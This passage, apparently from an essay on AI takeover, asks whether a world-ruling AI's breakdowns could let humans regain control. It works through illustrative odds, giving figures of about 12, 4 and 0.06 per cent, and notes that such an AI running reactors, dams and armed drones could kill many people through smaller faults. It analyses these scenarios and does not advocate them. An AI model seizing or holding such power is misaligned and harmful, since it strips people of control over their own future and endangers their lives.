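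A partial failure could also help people. If a fault disabled the ruler on one continent, people there might learn to run the power stations while the rest of the world still had food to send. But the ruler would probably repair the fault and would have strong reason to retake the continent. People would need a failure large enough to end the AI's power but mild enough to leave them alive, and no mechanism in the table above reliably produces one.

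That is why a high chance of failure offers so little comfort. Suppose, again only for illustration, that half of all failures leave nobody in power, that people survive half of those, and that in half of the cases they survive, they regain control before another AI takes it. Under a caretaker that was certain to fail one day, people would have about a 12 per cent chance of regaining control. Under the indifferent ruler that has a 1 in 50 chance each year of making the Earth uninhabitable, they would have about a 4 per cent chance if the ruler's yearly chance of failing were 1 in 100, and a 0.06 per cent chance if it were 1 in 10,000.

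A less reliable ruler would improve people's odds in the race, so they might hope for one. But an AI with a 1 in 100 chance of breaking down each year would also be running the reactors, dams and armed drones, and some of its smaller faults could kill large numbers of people before a larger fault ended its rule.
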